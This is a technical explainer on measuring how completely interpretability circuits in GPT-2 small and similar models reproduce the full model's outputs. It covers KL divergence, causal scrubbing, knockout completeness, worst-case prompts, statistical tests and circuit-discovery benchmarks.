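KL does penalise a circuit for giving high probability to tokens that the full model gives little or none, contrary to what the documentation claims. Suppose the full model's probabilities for three tokens are (0.9, 0.1, 0) and the circuit's are (0.45, 0.05, 0.5). The third token adds nothing to the sum directly, because its weight is zero. But probabilities add up to one, so giving half the probability to that token halves the probabilities of the other two. This makes the KL ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

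In general, if a circuit gives a share *s* of its probability to tokens that the model never outputs, the KL is at least −ln(1 − *s*). This penalty is indirect, so it is the same whether that share goes to one absurd word or is spread over a thousand. KL in the reverse order is much more sensitive to this error, and is infinite in the three-token example.

Mechanistic Validity also provides a script that computes the reverse KL and two symmetric measures. One of these, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averages the KL divergences of P and Q from the midpoint between them. For any two similar distributions, it is about a quarter of the KL. In the "Mary" example, it is 0.086 and the KL is 0.33, so a gap of this size doesn't indicate the type of error, although the documentation describes a Jensen–Shannon value far below the KL as a sign that the circuit mostly drops likely tokens.

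### What counts as a low score

The table gives the project's thresholds. To make them easier to interpret, the last column converts each one into a share of probability, *s*. A circuit would score −ln(1 − *s*) if it moved that share to tokens the model never outputs and kept everything else in proportion.

| KL divergence | Mechanistic Validity's interpretation | Equivalent stray probability |
|---|---|---|
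| Below 0.01 nats | Near-perfect match | Below 1% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 nats | Good circuit, minor discrepancies in the tail | 1% to 10% |
| 0.1 to 1 nat | Meaningful gaps, missing components | 10% to 63% |

The thresholds are reasonable rough guides, but the label for the middle band is misleading. If the full model gives two names a probability of 0.5 each and the circuit gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the KL divergence is 0.087 nats. That falls in the "good" band, although the two distributions differ only in the two most likely tokens. KL divergence gives little weight to the tail, so a score near 0.1 is more likely to reflect errors in high-probability tokens.

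Averaging can also hide failures. A circuit that matches the model perfectly on 95 prompts and is off by 1 nat on the other five has a mean of 0.05 nats. The highest values are worth reporting next to the mean, as with the scores for reworded prompts.

Very small KL scores can also be numerically wrong. Circuit searches often score each edge by the KL that results from ablating it alone, and most of these scores are tiny. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) checked such scores in four settings with a standard circuit-discovery library. In three settings, the computed score was wrong for 54–81% of the edges. On GPT-2 medium, only 38% of the 1,000 highest-scoring edges were correct. The errors occur in scores below about a millionth of a nat, so they can change which edges a search keeps, but they are far too small to affect whether a finished circuit falls below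 0.01.

### Causal scrubbing

A low KL divergence when everything outside the circuit is ablated is evidence about where the computation happens. It doesn't test the researcher's account of what each part does, because the parts inside the circuit keep their real activations. For example, swapping the labels "duplicate token head" and "name mover head" throughout the IOI circuit wouldn't change the KL divergence.

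Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a test that covers the labels too. The idea is that if a component represents only one fact about the input, its activation should be interchangeable with its activation on any other input that shares that fact. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, illustrates this with a small network that takes three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second number, and component D combines them by checking whether at least one is. The third number and a further component, C, are supposed to be irrelevant. The test has four steps:

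1. State the hypothesis as a graph. The researcher draws the supposed algorithm and matches each of its nodes to a part of the network. Parts of the network without a match count as irrelevant.
2. Find the equivalent inputs for each node. Two inputs are equivalent if the node has the same value on both. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) are equivalent for A, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. They are not equivalent for B, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't. They are equivalent for D, because each contains at least one number that passes.
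3. Resample the activations recursively. Starting from the output, the algorithm picks a random equivalent input for each relevant part and then repeats the process for whatever feeds into that part. Irrelevant parts get their activations from an arbitrary input.
4. Compare the scrubbed network's output with the original's, averaged over many runs.

The third step can combine many inputs in one run. To compute D for (5, 6, 7), the algorithm might choose (8, 0, 4), on which A's check succeeds and B's fails. It could then take A's activation from (9, 1, 2), on which A's check also succeeds, and B's from (2, 3, 8), on which B's also fails. If the hypothesis is right, D should still indicate that one of the numbers passed. When Redwood Research tested a detailed hypothesis about a network that checks whether parentheses are balanced, each run combined up to 51 inputs.

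In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) explain that ablation in ordinary circuit tests changes only the connections outside the circuit, while causal scrubbing changes every connection in the network. Conmy and colleagues treat the ablation in ACDC as a special case of causal scrubbing. The hypothesis behind ACDC's ablation is only that some parts matter and others don't. It doesn't specify what the relevant parts represent, so it doesn't allow swaps among them.

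A researcher might claim that the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit carry only the position of the repeated name. Causal scrubbing would then replace the heads' activations with those from prompts with different names in the same positions. The model's preference for the right name should weaken, because Wang and colleagues showed through interventions that these heads also carry the name's identity. Ablating everything outside the circuit would not reveal this mistake.

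Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, showed that causal scrubbing can detect a wrong algorithm when the right one is known. They built a graph that adds four digits in a fixed order and tested hypotheses with all 24 possible orders. The error was 0 for the correct order and for the one that only swaps the first two digits, since the swap doesn't change any intermediate sum. The other orders gave higher errors, which grew with the number of wrong intermediate sums. Every hypothesis contained the same digits and additions, so a test of location alone could not have distinguished them.

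A more detailed hypothesis usually gets a lower score, because each additional claim about what a component represents allows more swaps. In the parentheses network, two partial versions of the explanation recovered 88% and 84% of the performance, but their combination recovered 72%. A high score for a vague hypothesis may therefore be less impressive than a moderate score for a precise one.

### Why the choice of loss or KL matters

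The original version of causal scrubbing doesn't use KL. Redwood Research measured the loss, which is the model's error relative to the correct answers, and reported how much of the model's performance survived:

recovered performance = [loss(random) − loss(scrubbed)] / [loss(random) − loss(original)]

Here "random" means the loss after shuffling the correct answers. A score of 100% means that the scrubbed model performs as well as the original on average, but the two can still give different outputs.

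Scheurer and colleagues constructed cases in which this difference leads to the wrong conclusion. In one of them, the network receives a list of numbers that ends in either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the sum of the list. The network computes the sum but always adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter. Causal scrubbing therefore replaces it at random, with four equally likely results:

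| Real last number | Replacement | Change in output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | +2 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The lower error in the second row cancels out the higher error in the third, so the mean error is still 2. The false hypothesis therefore recovers 100% of the performance, even though the output changed in half of the cases.

The other example has the same structure. The inputs are two bits, and the correct answer is 1 if the bits differ. The network outputs the first bit, but the hypothesis is that it outputs the second. Each bit matches the correct answer half of the time, so the scrubbed loss equals the original loss. This example is less convincing as a failure of the percentage score, because random answers are also right half of the time, which makes the denominator zero and the percentage undefined.

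KL would detect both the wrong bit and the wrong sum if the networks produced probabilities. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.9 to the first bit. Causal scrubbing changes that bit in half of the runs, and each change produces a KL of 1.76 nats, so the mean is 0.88. Outputs that improve can't offset outputs that get worse, because any change in the distribution makes the KL positive. The mean KL can be zero only if the outputs match on every prompt. This rules out the cancellation that Scheurer and colleagues suggested might still occur with KL, since the problem comes from averaging. Averaging can still make a few large failures look small.

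In the comments on the post, one commenter asked why causal scrubbing doesn't compare the two models' outputs directly. Another defended the average loss, because researchers sometimes only want to explain why a model performs well. Computations inside a network can interfere with each other and add what amounts to random noise to the output. An explanation that leaves out this noise scores poorly on KL divergence, even if it correctly identifies the mechanism behind the model's accuracy. The first commenter replied that such an explanation is inadequate, because a component that has no net effect on accuracy for one set of inputs may be important for another. For example, a leftover memorised rule might add only harmless noise on the test set but cause errors on other inputs.

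The average loss is suitable for a claim about a model's accuracy on a particular set of prompts. A claim about how the model produces its outputs must also cover the noise, so KL is the better measure of whether an explanation is complete. However, a correct account of how GPT-2 small chooses between "Mary" and "John" can get a high KL because it omits components that affect the probability of "the" or "his".

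With either metric, causal scrubbing can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. If every IOI prompt mentions the right name first, "the first name" and "the name that occurs once" allow the same swaps, so both pass the test. Adding prompts with the names in the other order separates them. Causal scrubbing also can't test a swap if no other input shares the required property.

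The test also treats each node of the hypothesis as a black box. If a node's label is "sorts the list", any sorting method passes the test. To find out whether the network uses a specific method, the researcher has to divide that node into the method's individual steps.

Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. One of the developers of causal scrubbing later commented on Redwood Research's post that they had made a substantial mistake in thinking they knew what such numbers mean. The developer would have taken a score of 95% as a sign that an explanation is basically correct, but could not say how wrong an explanation with a score of 20% or 50% is.

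### Completeness under knockout

"Completeness" has an older meaning in circuit research. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it contains all the components that the model uses for the task. To test this, they remove the same components from both the circuit and the full model and check whether the two still behave alike. For a circuit C, a full model M and any set K of components from the circuit:

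incompleteness score = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

F is the mean logit difference. The score should be small for every K, and when K is empty, it equals the ordinary gap in faithfulness.

The reason for this test is redundancy. Suppose that heads A and B form an OR gate, so that either one is enough to produce the right answer. With at least one of the heads, the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1, and with neither, it gives each of them 0.5. A researcher finds head A and leaves out head B:

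| | "Mary" in full model | "Mary" in circuit | KL divergence | Gap in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Head A removed from both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.37 nats | 2.2 |

The circuit has zero KL divergence from the full model even though it omits half of the mechanism. Causal scrubbing doesn't detect the omission either, because head A still produces the answer after head B's activation is replaced. Only removing head A shows that the full model has another way to get the answer.

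The backup name movers in the IOI circuit are an example of this. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup and negative name movers. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away, so the less complete circuit looked better by faithfulness alone. But when they removed random sets of heads or a whole class of heads from both the simpler circuit and the full model, the circuit lost much more of the behaviour.

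The 26-head circuit passed those checks but failed a harder one. Its heads form about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues searched for damaging subsets by adding one head at a time. The worst one found had an incompleteness score of 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. The model must therefore have other ways to do the task that the circuit doesn't include, although it may use them only when many of its heads are missing. Most of the subsets the search found mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

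Testing every subset is impractical, so many researchers now remove the entire circuit and measure whether the rest of the model can still do the task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls this measure completeness, and a perfect circuit scores 0 because none of the behaviour remains. Bayat Makou and colleagues list the same kind of test under necessity, with "completeness" in brackets. The test works well in the OR-gate example, since removing head A leaves head B to produce the answer. But it covers only one of the many possible knockouts, and it doesn't show whether the circuit can do the task alone.

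### Finding both inputs of an OR gate

Searches that minimise KL tend to produce this kind of omission. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer in which two heads feed an OR gate, and ACDC found only one of them. Removing the first head it tested didn't change the output, so ACDC deleted that head's edge. The output then depended on the other head, so ACDC kept it. The order of the search therefore determines which head ends up in the circuit.

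Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, address this by combining the two directions of patching: noising, which puts corrupted activations into a clean run, and denoising, which restores clean ones in a corrupted run. They consider three ways in which several inputs can jointly affect a component:

| Type of gate | Noising one input | Denoising one input | Found by |
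|---|---|---|---|
| AND (needs every input) | Effect disappears | No change | Noising |
| OR (needs any one input) | No change | Effect returns | Denoising |
| ADDER (inputs add up) | Effect shrinks | Part of the effect returns | Both |

Most circuit searches use only noising, so they find all the inputs to AND and ADDER gates but miss some inputs to OR gates. Chen and colleagues instead look for the circuit that minimises the sum of two divergences. The first is the usual faithfulness measure, which compares the full model's output on the clean prompt with the circuit's output when everything outside the circuit is corrupted. The second measures how far the output on the corrupted prompt moves when everything outside the circuit is restored to its clean values. If the circuit is complete, this restoration should not bring the behaviour back.

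In the example with two heads, a circuit with only head A has a divergence of 0 on the first measure. The second measure restores everything outside the circuit, including head B, which raises the probability of "Mary" from 0.5 to 0.9 and gives a divergence of 0.51 nats. Adding head B to the circuit reduces this to 0, so using the second measure in the search favors keeping both heads.

Comparing noising and denoising also indicates the type of each gate. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, edges found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and edges found by both belong to ADDER gates. This works only if the two methods find circuits of about the same size. If one circuit is much larger, it contains extra ADDER edges that the other lacks, and the comparison misclassifies them.

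Chen and colleagues checked the classification on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. For OR gates, removing one edge barely changed the KL. For AND gates, removing one edge had about the same effect as removing two, and for ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. The single-edge results partly follow from how they defined the gates, but removing pairs is a new test. The gates also fit the known IOI circuit. OR gates almost always combined heads with the same function, as expected of backups, while AND gates usually combined heads with different functions.

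They then compared the combined method with noising alone on three tasks, using three search algorithms and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. They measured both KL and task accuracy, since some researchers argue that KL gives too much weight to irrelevant vocabulary. Removing a circuit found by the combined method damaged the model's performance more than removing one of equal size found by noising alone, so the combined method's circuits left out less of the mechanism. These circuits were about as faithful as those from noising alone and more faithful than those from denoising alone. The combined method doesn't identify other kinds of interaction, such as a component that responds when exactly one of its two inputs is active.

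### When the task is too easy

A low KL may also result from the task rather than the circuit. If the clean and corrupted prompts lead to almost the same output, replacing activations changes the output very little, so even an empty circuit gets a low score. Mechanistic Validity acknowledges that its KL test can't distinguish a complete circuit from a simple task.

The usual solution is the normalisation mentioned for reworded prompts, which compares the circuit with a fully ablated model. *MechRL* (2026) uses this score:

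normalised score = 1 − KL(circuit) / KL(every edge cut)

"Every edge cut" means every connection carries its activation from the corrupted prompt. As with faithfulness, a perfect circuit scores 1, an empty circuit scores 0, and one that does worse than an empty circuit scores below 0.

Suppose a circuit's KL is 0.05 nats, which counts as good on the project's scale. If cutting every edge gives a KL of 2 nats, the normalised score is 0.975, so the circuit accounts for nearly all of the difference. If cutting every edge gives only 0.06 nats, the score is 0.17, and the circuit does little better than an empty one.

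In the earlier example, the circuit had a perfect logit difference but a KL of 0.33 nats. If cutting every edge swaps the probabilities of "Mary" and "John" and leaves the rest unchanged, the KL is 1.17 nats. The normalised score is then 0.71, while faithfulness by logit difference is 100%.

The normalised score depends heavily on the type of ablation. Setting every activation to zero may produce an output that has little to do with the prompt. If the KL for the fully ablated model is then 8 nats, a circuit with a KL of 0.33 scores 0.96 instead of 0.71. Normalised scores are comparable only if they use the same type of ablation, and reporting the KL in nats as well helps. As with the recovery fraction, a small denominator makes the score unstable.

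As another baseline, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size. Every circuit did better than all of its random counterparts. This shows that the task isn't so easy that any set of edges would do well, but it's a weak test for circuits that a search selected for their scores.

Conmy and colleagues used a stricter control to test the search itself. They scrambled a trained model's weights so that it no longer performed the task, then searched it for a circuit that matched the original model's output. All the search methods reached a much lower KL on the trained model than on the scrambled one. However, some of them, especially those that used zero ablation, also reduced the KL on the scrambled model, even though it had no mechanism to find.

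## How complete are published circuits by this measure?

The IOI circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference under mean ablation, the best-known score for a circuit in a language model. Because Wang and colleagues specified where in the prompt each head acts, the circuit reaches this score with only 1.1% of the possible pairs of head and token position. It scores worse on KL divergence, which compares the whole output.

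### KL scores for three circuits

Conmy and colleagues computed the KL divergence for the IOI circuit and two others that researchers had found by hand, using resample ablation on every edge outside each circuit. The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, performs the year task. The docstring circuit completes the documentation of a Python function with the name of the next parameter. It is in a four-layer transformer without MLP layers, trained on ordinary text and Python code.

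| Circuit | Edges in circuit | Mean KL | Task score of circuit | Task score of full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1,041 of 32,923 | 0.44 nats | Logit difference 3.24 | 4.11 |
| Greater-than | 262 of 32,923 | 0.078 nats | Probability difference 72% | 84% |
| Docstring | 37 of 1,377 | 1.1 nats | Logit difference −1.6 | 0.48 |

The probability difference is the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones.

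Only the greater-than circuit falls in the "good" band on Mechanistic Validity's scale. The IOI circuit has "meaningful gaps", and the docstring circuit is beyond the end of the scale. When a token is sampled from the full model, the greater-than circuit typically gives that token 93% of the probability the full model gives it, the IOI circuit 64% and the docstring circuit 33%.

The IOI and greater-than circuits look about equally good by task score alone, keeping 79% and 86% of the model's score, but the IOI circuit's KL is more than five times as high. The task scores are only roughly comparable, because one uses logits and the other uses probabilities.

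The docstring circuit does badly on both measures. Its logit difference is negative, which means that, on average, at least one wrong parameter name gets a higher logit than the right one. The reconstruction may explain some of this. The researchers who found the circuit had no software for testing individual edges, and Conmy and colleagues rebuilt the edges from their description. But when every connection between the circuit's heads is included (464 edges), the KL is still 0.83 nats and the logit difference is still negative.

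The KL also depends on how many edges the circuit has. The full model has a KL of 0 by definition, so a researcher can always reach a low score by keeping enough edges. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC, their KL-based pruning algorithm, on the docstring task, a high threshold left 34 edges and a KL of 1.2 nats, while a lower one left 258 edges and a KL of 0.33. On the IOI task, one threshold left nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand. A threshold about 14 times lower left 443 edges, including connections to several heads that Wang and colleagues had not identified. ACDC does not determine which of these results should count as the circuit.

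### The same circuit under other ablations

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven circuit studies and found that no two had made the same choices about what to ablate and how. They then retested the IOI circuit's logit difference while varying those choices:

- Cutting individual edges gave much higher scores than ablating whole heads.
- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
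- Ignoring the circuit's token positions lowered the scores.
- Computing the mean activations from more prompts raised the scores.
- Prompts in BABA order scored higher than prompts in ABBA order.

Wang and colleagues specify which heads feed into which others and at which tokens, so the closest test of their claim cuts individual edges at specific token positions. Under mean ablation, that test gave a median score well above 100%. By this measure, the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does, not slightly less strongly, as one would infer from the 87% score.

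The score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, this method gives 89%. Taking the ratio for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging per-prompt percentages also gave substantially higher scores on the IOI data.

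Those percentages also varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands. The extreme values probably come from prompts on which the full model barely distinguishes the names. But even the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. An average near 100% can therefore include prompts on which the circuit overshoots and others on which it falls short. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have low variance as well as a good mean.

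These experiments used the logit difference, but the choice of ablation also affects KL. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the docstring task with zero ablation, it found a circuit with 177 edges and a KL of 3.35 nats, compared with 98 edges and 0.67 nats when they used corrupted activations and the same threshold.

Miller and colleagues give an example in which two ablations correctly identify different circuits in the same model. They used Tracr, a tool that compiles a simple program into the weights of a small transformer, so the algorithm is known in advance. The program computes what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter "x". One edge in the model carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same in every prompt. A complete circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resample ablation, which replaces it with an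 identical copy.

Conmy and colleagues searched this model with corrupted activations but compared the results with the circuit required under zero ablation. All three search methods they tested seemed to miss part of that circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score edges instead of whole components and compared the results with the circuit required under resample ablation. All three methods then recovered that circuit perfectly.

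### The worst prompts

A circuit with a low average KL may also fail completely on some prompts. To find such prompts, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) computed the KL for the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits on a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts per task. The paper used resample ablation on edges and reported the highest values as well as the mean.

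They paired clean and corrupted prompts in two ways. Matched pairs follow the original studies. In the IOI task, for example, the corrupted prompt has the same place and object as the clean one but different names. Random pairs combine any clean prompt with any corrupted prompt from the same task.

| KL in nats | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs: mean | 0.59 | 0.08 | 1.38 |
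| Matched pairs: 99th percentile | 2.49 | 0.33 | 4.57 |
| Matched pairs: maximum | 8.83 | 0.60 | 9.97 |
| Random pairs: mean | 5.15 | 2.09 | 3.91 |
| Random pairs: 99th percentile | 9.25 | 4.23 | 8.03 |
| Random pairs: maximum | 14.64 | 5.31 | 12.07 |

On matched pairs, the IOI circuit's worst KL is 8.83 nats, 15 times its mean. At that KL, the circuit typically gives a token sampled from the model about 1/7,000 of the probability the model gives it. In 1% of pairs, the KL is above 2.49 nats, and the circuit typically gives such a token less than a tenth of the model's probability.

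The failing IOI prompts look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and then "Jacob gave a necklace to". The full model predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob" with high confidence. In all ten of the worst-matched cases the paper lists, the model's top prediction is the right name and the circuit's is the repeated one. The circuit is therefore failing at the task itself in these cases, not just giving unrelated words the wrong probabilities.

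uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst prompts involve romantic objects. A kiss or a necklace appears in seven of the ten matched cases, although these are only two of the eight objects in the dataset. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. They didn't test this idea, and a basketball appears in two of the other three cases. However, Wang and colleagues' explanation gives the object no role at all, so any strong dependence on it is a sign that the explanation is missing something.

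The greater-than circuit fails much less seriously. For a period that starts in 1520, the model's most likely endings are 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's are 21, 23 and 22. All six are valid, so an accuracy test would not detect the difference. The KL divergence is 0.60 nats because the circuit does not reproduce the model's bias towards round numbers. The docstring circuit's worst errors are more basic. In most of them, it names a parameter that the documentation has already covered.

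The much higher scores on random pairs are harder to interpret. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend random pairing by arguing that places and objects aren't part of the IOI explanation, so changing them shouldn't matter. But the model may use the place or object to set the probabilities of words such as "the" and "them", so some of the increase may come from information the IOI explanation was never meant to cover.

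Some of the listed random-pair results are also inconsistent. One has a reported KL of 13.35 nats, even though the circuit's most likely token is the right name. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the most likely one must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,257, and the name can add at most 10.8 nats to the KL. The model gives the other tokens too little probability for them to add the rest. The matched results don't have this problem and are the stronger evidence.

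Published mean KLs for the IOI circuit range from 0.44 to 5.15 nats, all under resample ablation. A mean KL is meaningful only if the researcher also reports the type of ablation, the clean and corrupted prompts, the size of the circuit and the spread of the scores.

Measuring the spread takes many more prompts than measuring the mean. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that about 1,050 independent pairs are enough to put an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, if the researcher uses the 99.5th percentile of the sample as the bound. A bound on the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes about 31,000 pairs. Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts from a single template for their IOI experiments. The listed failures also vary little in wording, since all ten matched cases use the same sentence frame.

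### Statistical tests of six circuits

None of these scores has a natural pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, addressed this by defining what an ideal circuit would do and testing statistically whether published circuits do it. They used three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** The circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to get the better task score on a random prompt. The test allows the circuit's share of wins to differ from 50% by up to 10 percentage points.
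- **Independence:** After the researcher ablates the circuit, the remaining model's task scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's. Any relationship suggests that some of the relevant information is outside the circuit.
- **Minimality:** Removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. As a comparison, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and measure the effect of removing one of its new edges.

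The tests covered the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits, two circuits in Tracr models, and an induction circuit in a two-layer transformer. The induction circuit continues repeated sequences. For example, it completes "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

| Circuit | Prompts on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | None, as scores are identical | Pass | Pass | Pass |
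| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The paper contradicts itself on whether the docstring circuit is minimal. The main results list minimality as a pass, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges differ significantly from irrelevant ones. Even if that result counts as a pass, the four circuits that researchers found in trained models together passed only three of their twelve tests.

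The equivalence failures are of limited use because the test counts how often a circuit outscores the model and ignores the margin. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt fails as clearly as one that can't do the task. A circuit could also wrongly pass by doing much better than the model on half of the prompts and much worse on the rest. KL would distinguish both cases from real agreement.

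Passing the independence test means only that the test found no relationship between the scores. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss a real relationship, so the induction circuit's pass is weak evidence that it contains everything relevant. A failure can also reflect a very small effect. The greater-than circuit failed even though the measure of dependence was zero to three decimal places.

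In their minimality tests, Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and about 20% of the IOI circuit's with little effect on faithfulness. The IOI circuit therefore includes connections that contribute very little, as well as omitting mechanisms that the model uses. In Wang and colleagues' own check of the IOI circuit, every head had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference once they had removed suitable other heads. The two results are compatible because a head can matter even if some of its connections contribute very little.

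Shi and colleagues also ran two easier tests, which compare a circuit with random circuits made from complete paths between the input and the output. In these tests, they measured faithfulness by the squared difference in task score. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits did better than random circuits with 30%. These are strong results for such small circuits, although a random circuit may do badly because it lacks a few crucial edges.

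The second easier test compares the damage from ablating each circuit with the damage from ablating random edges. Ablating any of the four circuits did more damage than ablating an equally large set of edges from the rest of the model. But when the replacement activations came from corrupted prompts, ablating the IOI and greater-than circuits did more damage than ablating the entire model. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage alone isn't enough to judge a circuit's quality.

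### Benchmarks and newer circuits

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2 small and even smaller models. Mueller and colleagues' MIB benchmark includes models with up to 8 billion parameters and adds arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions to the IOI task. GPT-2 small answers 92% of the IOI prompts correctly but less than 10% in every other task, so most of the benchmark requires the larger models.

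MIB ranks methods for finding circuits, and not individual circuits. Each method has to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. The benchmark then plots faithfulness against size and computes two scores from the curve:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, so it rewards circuits that are good at the task, even if they outperform the model.
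- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. Zero is best, and both overshooting and undershooting make it worse.

CMD is closer to a measure of completeness, but both scores use the logit difference, so a method could get a perfect CMD with circuits that have a high KL. The scores also give little weight to small circuits, because the horizontal axis is the proportion of edges. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing with up to 5% of the edges and match the model from 10% upwards. Its CMD is only about 0.07, although it fails completely at the size of the published IOI circuit, which has about 3% of the edges.

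In Mueller and colleagues' comparison, the best-performing methods were attribution methods, which use gradients to estimate the effect of each edge, and mask optimisation, which learns which edges to keep. The private IOI test set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data, to discourage circuits that work only for particular words. The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, so researchers can check directly whether a method finds the right edges.

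Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed the models rather than the method of finding circuits. They trained transformers with most of the weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections, and then pruned them to isolate the part responsible for each task. They tested these circuits with mean ablation and found that even a partial causal scrubbing test was much harder to pass. The mean-ablation scores are therefore better evidence of which components matter than of what each one represents.

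*MechRL* uses the normalised KL score directly in its search for circuits. The researcher trained a policy by reinforcement learning to remove edges from GPT-2 small while keeping the score above a target. Training used four versions each of the IOI, greater-than and docstring tasks, and the policy then searched for circuits for seven other behaviours. The table compares some of its circuits with the smallest ACDC circuit that scored at least 0.9, or with ACDC's best attempt where none reached 0.9. All the scores use activations from corrupted prompts.

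| Behaviour | Policy: edges | Policy: score | ACDC: edges | ACDC: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1,123 | 0.96 | 211 | 0.90 |
| Greater-than | 464 | 0.98 | 84 | 0.94 |
| Docstring | 725 | 0.89 | 502 | 0.94 |
| Capital of a country | 650 | 0.89 | 113 | 0.72 |

Size matters here too, since ACDC's circuits were smaller for nine of the ten behaviours in the full comparison.

*MechRL* also tests whether the circuits for the seven new behaviours are necessary and whether their particular edges matter. With the circuit ablated, the rest of the model scored between −0.05 and 0.04, about the same as cutting every edge. This is some evidence that the circuits don't leave out a backup mechanism that could do the task alone. Random circuits of the same size scored 0.00 for every behaviour. That control is easier to pass than Shi and colleagues' version, because a random set of edges may not form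 any complete path from input to output.

The high scores also come partly from selection, since the search optimises the score and keeps the best of 16 attempts. Each behaviour has only 20 pairs of prompts, too few to reveal rare failures reliably. If 1% of pairs produce a large error, as in the IOI results of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, a random sample of 20 has about an 82% chance of containing none of them.

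## Does a circuit found on one wording work on another?

Researchers can test this by keeping a circuit fixed and scoring it on prompts that weren't used to find it. In the published experiments, circuits usually still work when the prompts use new places, objects and verbs, and often when they use a new sentence frame. They fail more often when the prompts add people or items to keep track of. The main exception is a strict paraphrase test on maths word problems, where circuits lost much of their effect. These experiments mostly measured logit differences or accuracy, not KL divergence, so they don't show whether the circuits also reproduce the rest of the model's output distribution on reworded prompts.

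### New words and names

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) tested individual heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The original prompts combined 16 names, seven places and seven objects in the frame "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Munigety patched one head at a time at the last token, using corrupted prompts with different names. The table gives the fraction of the logit difference that each head recovered.

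| Head | Original prompts | New places and objects | New sentence frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 (layer 9, head 9) | 1.02 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| L9H6 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| L10H0 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| L10H7 | −0.54 | −0.58 | −0.54 |
| Full model's logit difference | 3.73 | 3.47 | 3.22 |

The three heads with positive scores are name movers. Munigety calls L10H7 a backup head, but Wang and colleagues classified it as a negative name mover, which fits its negative score. Replacing the places and objects with words such as "airport" and "coin" hardly changed any of the scores.

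Munigety also tried eight new names, including Anna and Peter. The model chose the right name every time, with a logit difference of 3.83. Munigety reports that the same heads remained important but doesn't give their scores. Longer names such as Bartholomew were harder to test because GPT-2 splits them into several tokens, which spreads information about the name over several positions.

### New sentence frames

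The last column of the table comes from prompts such as "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed a drink to". This wording has different verbs and adds words around the repeated name, but the heads' scores barely changed.

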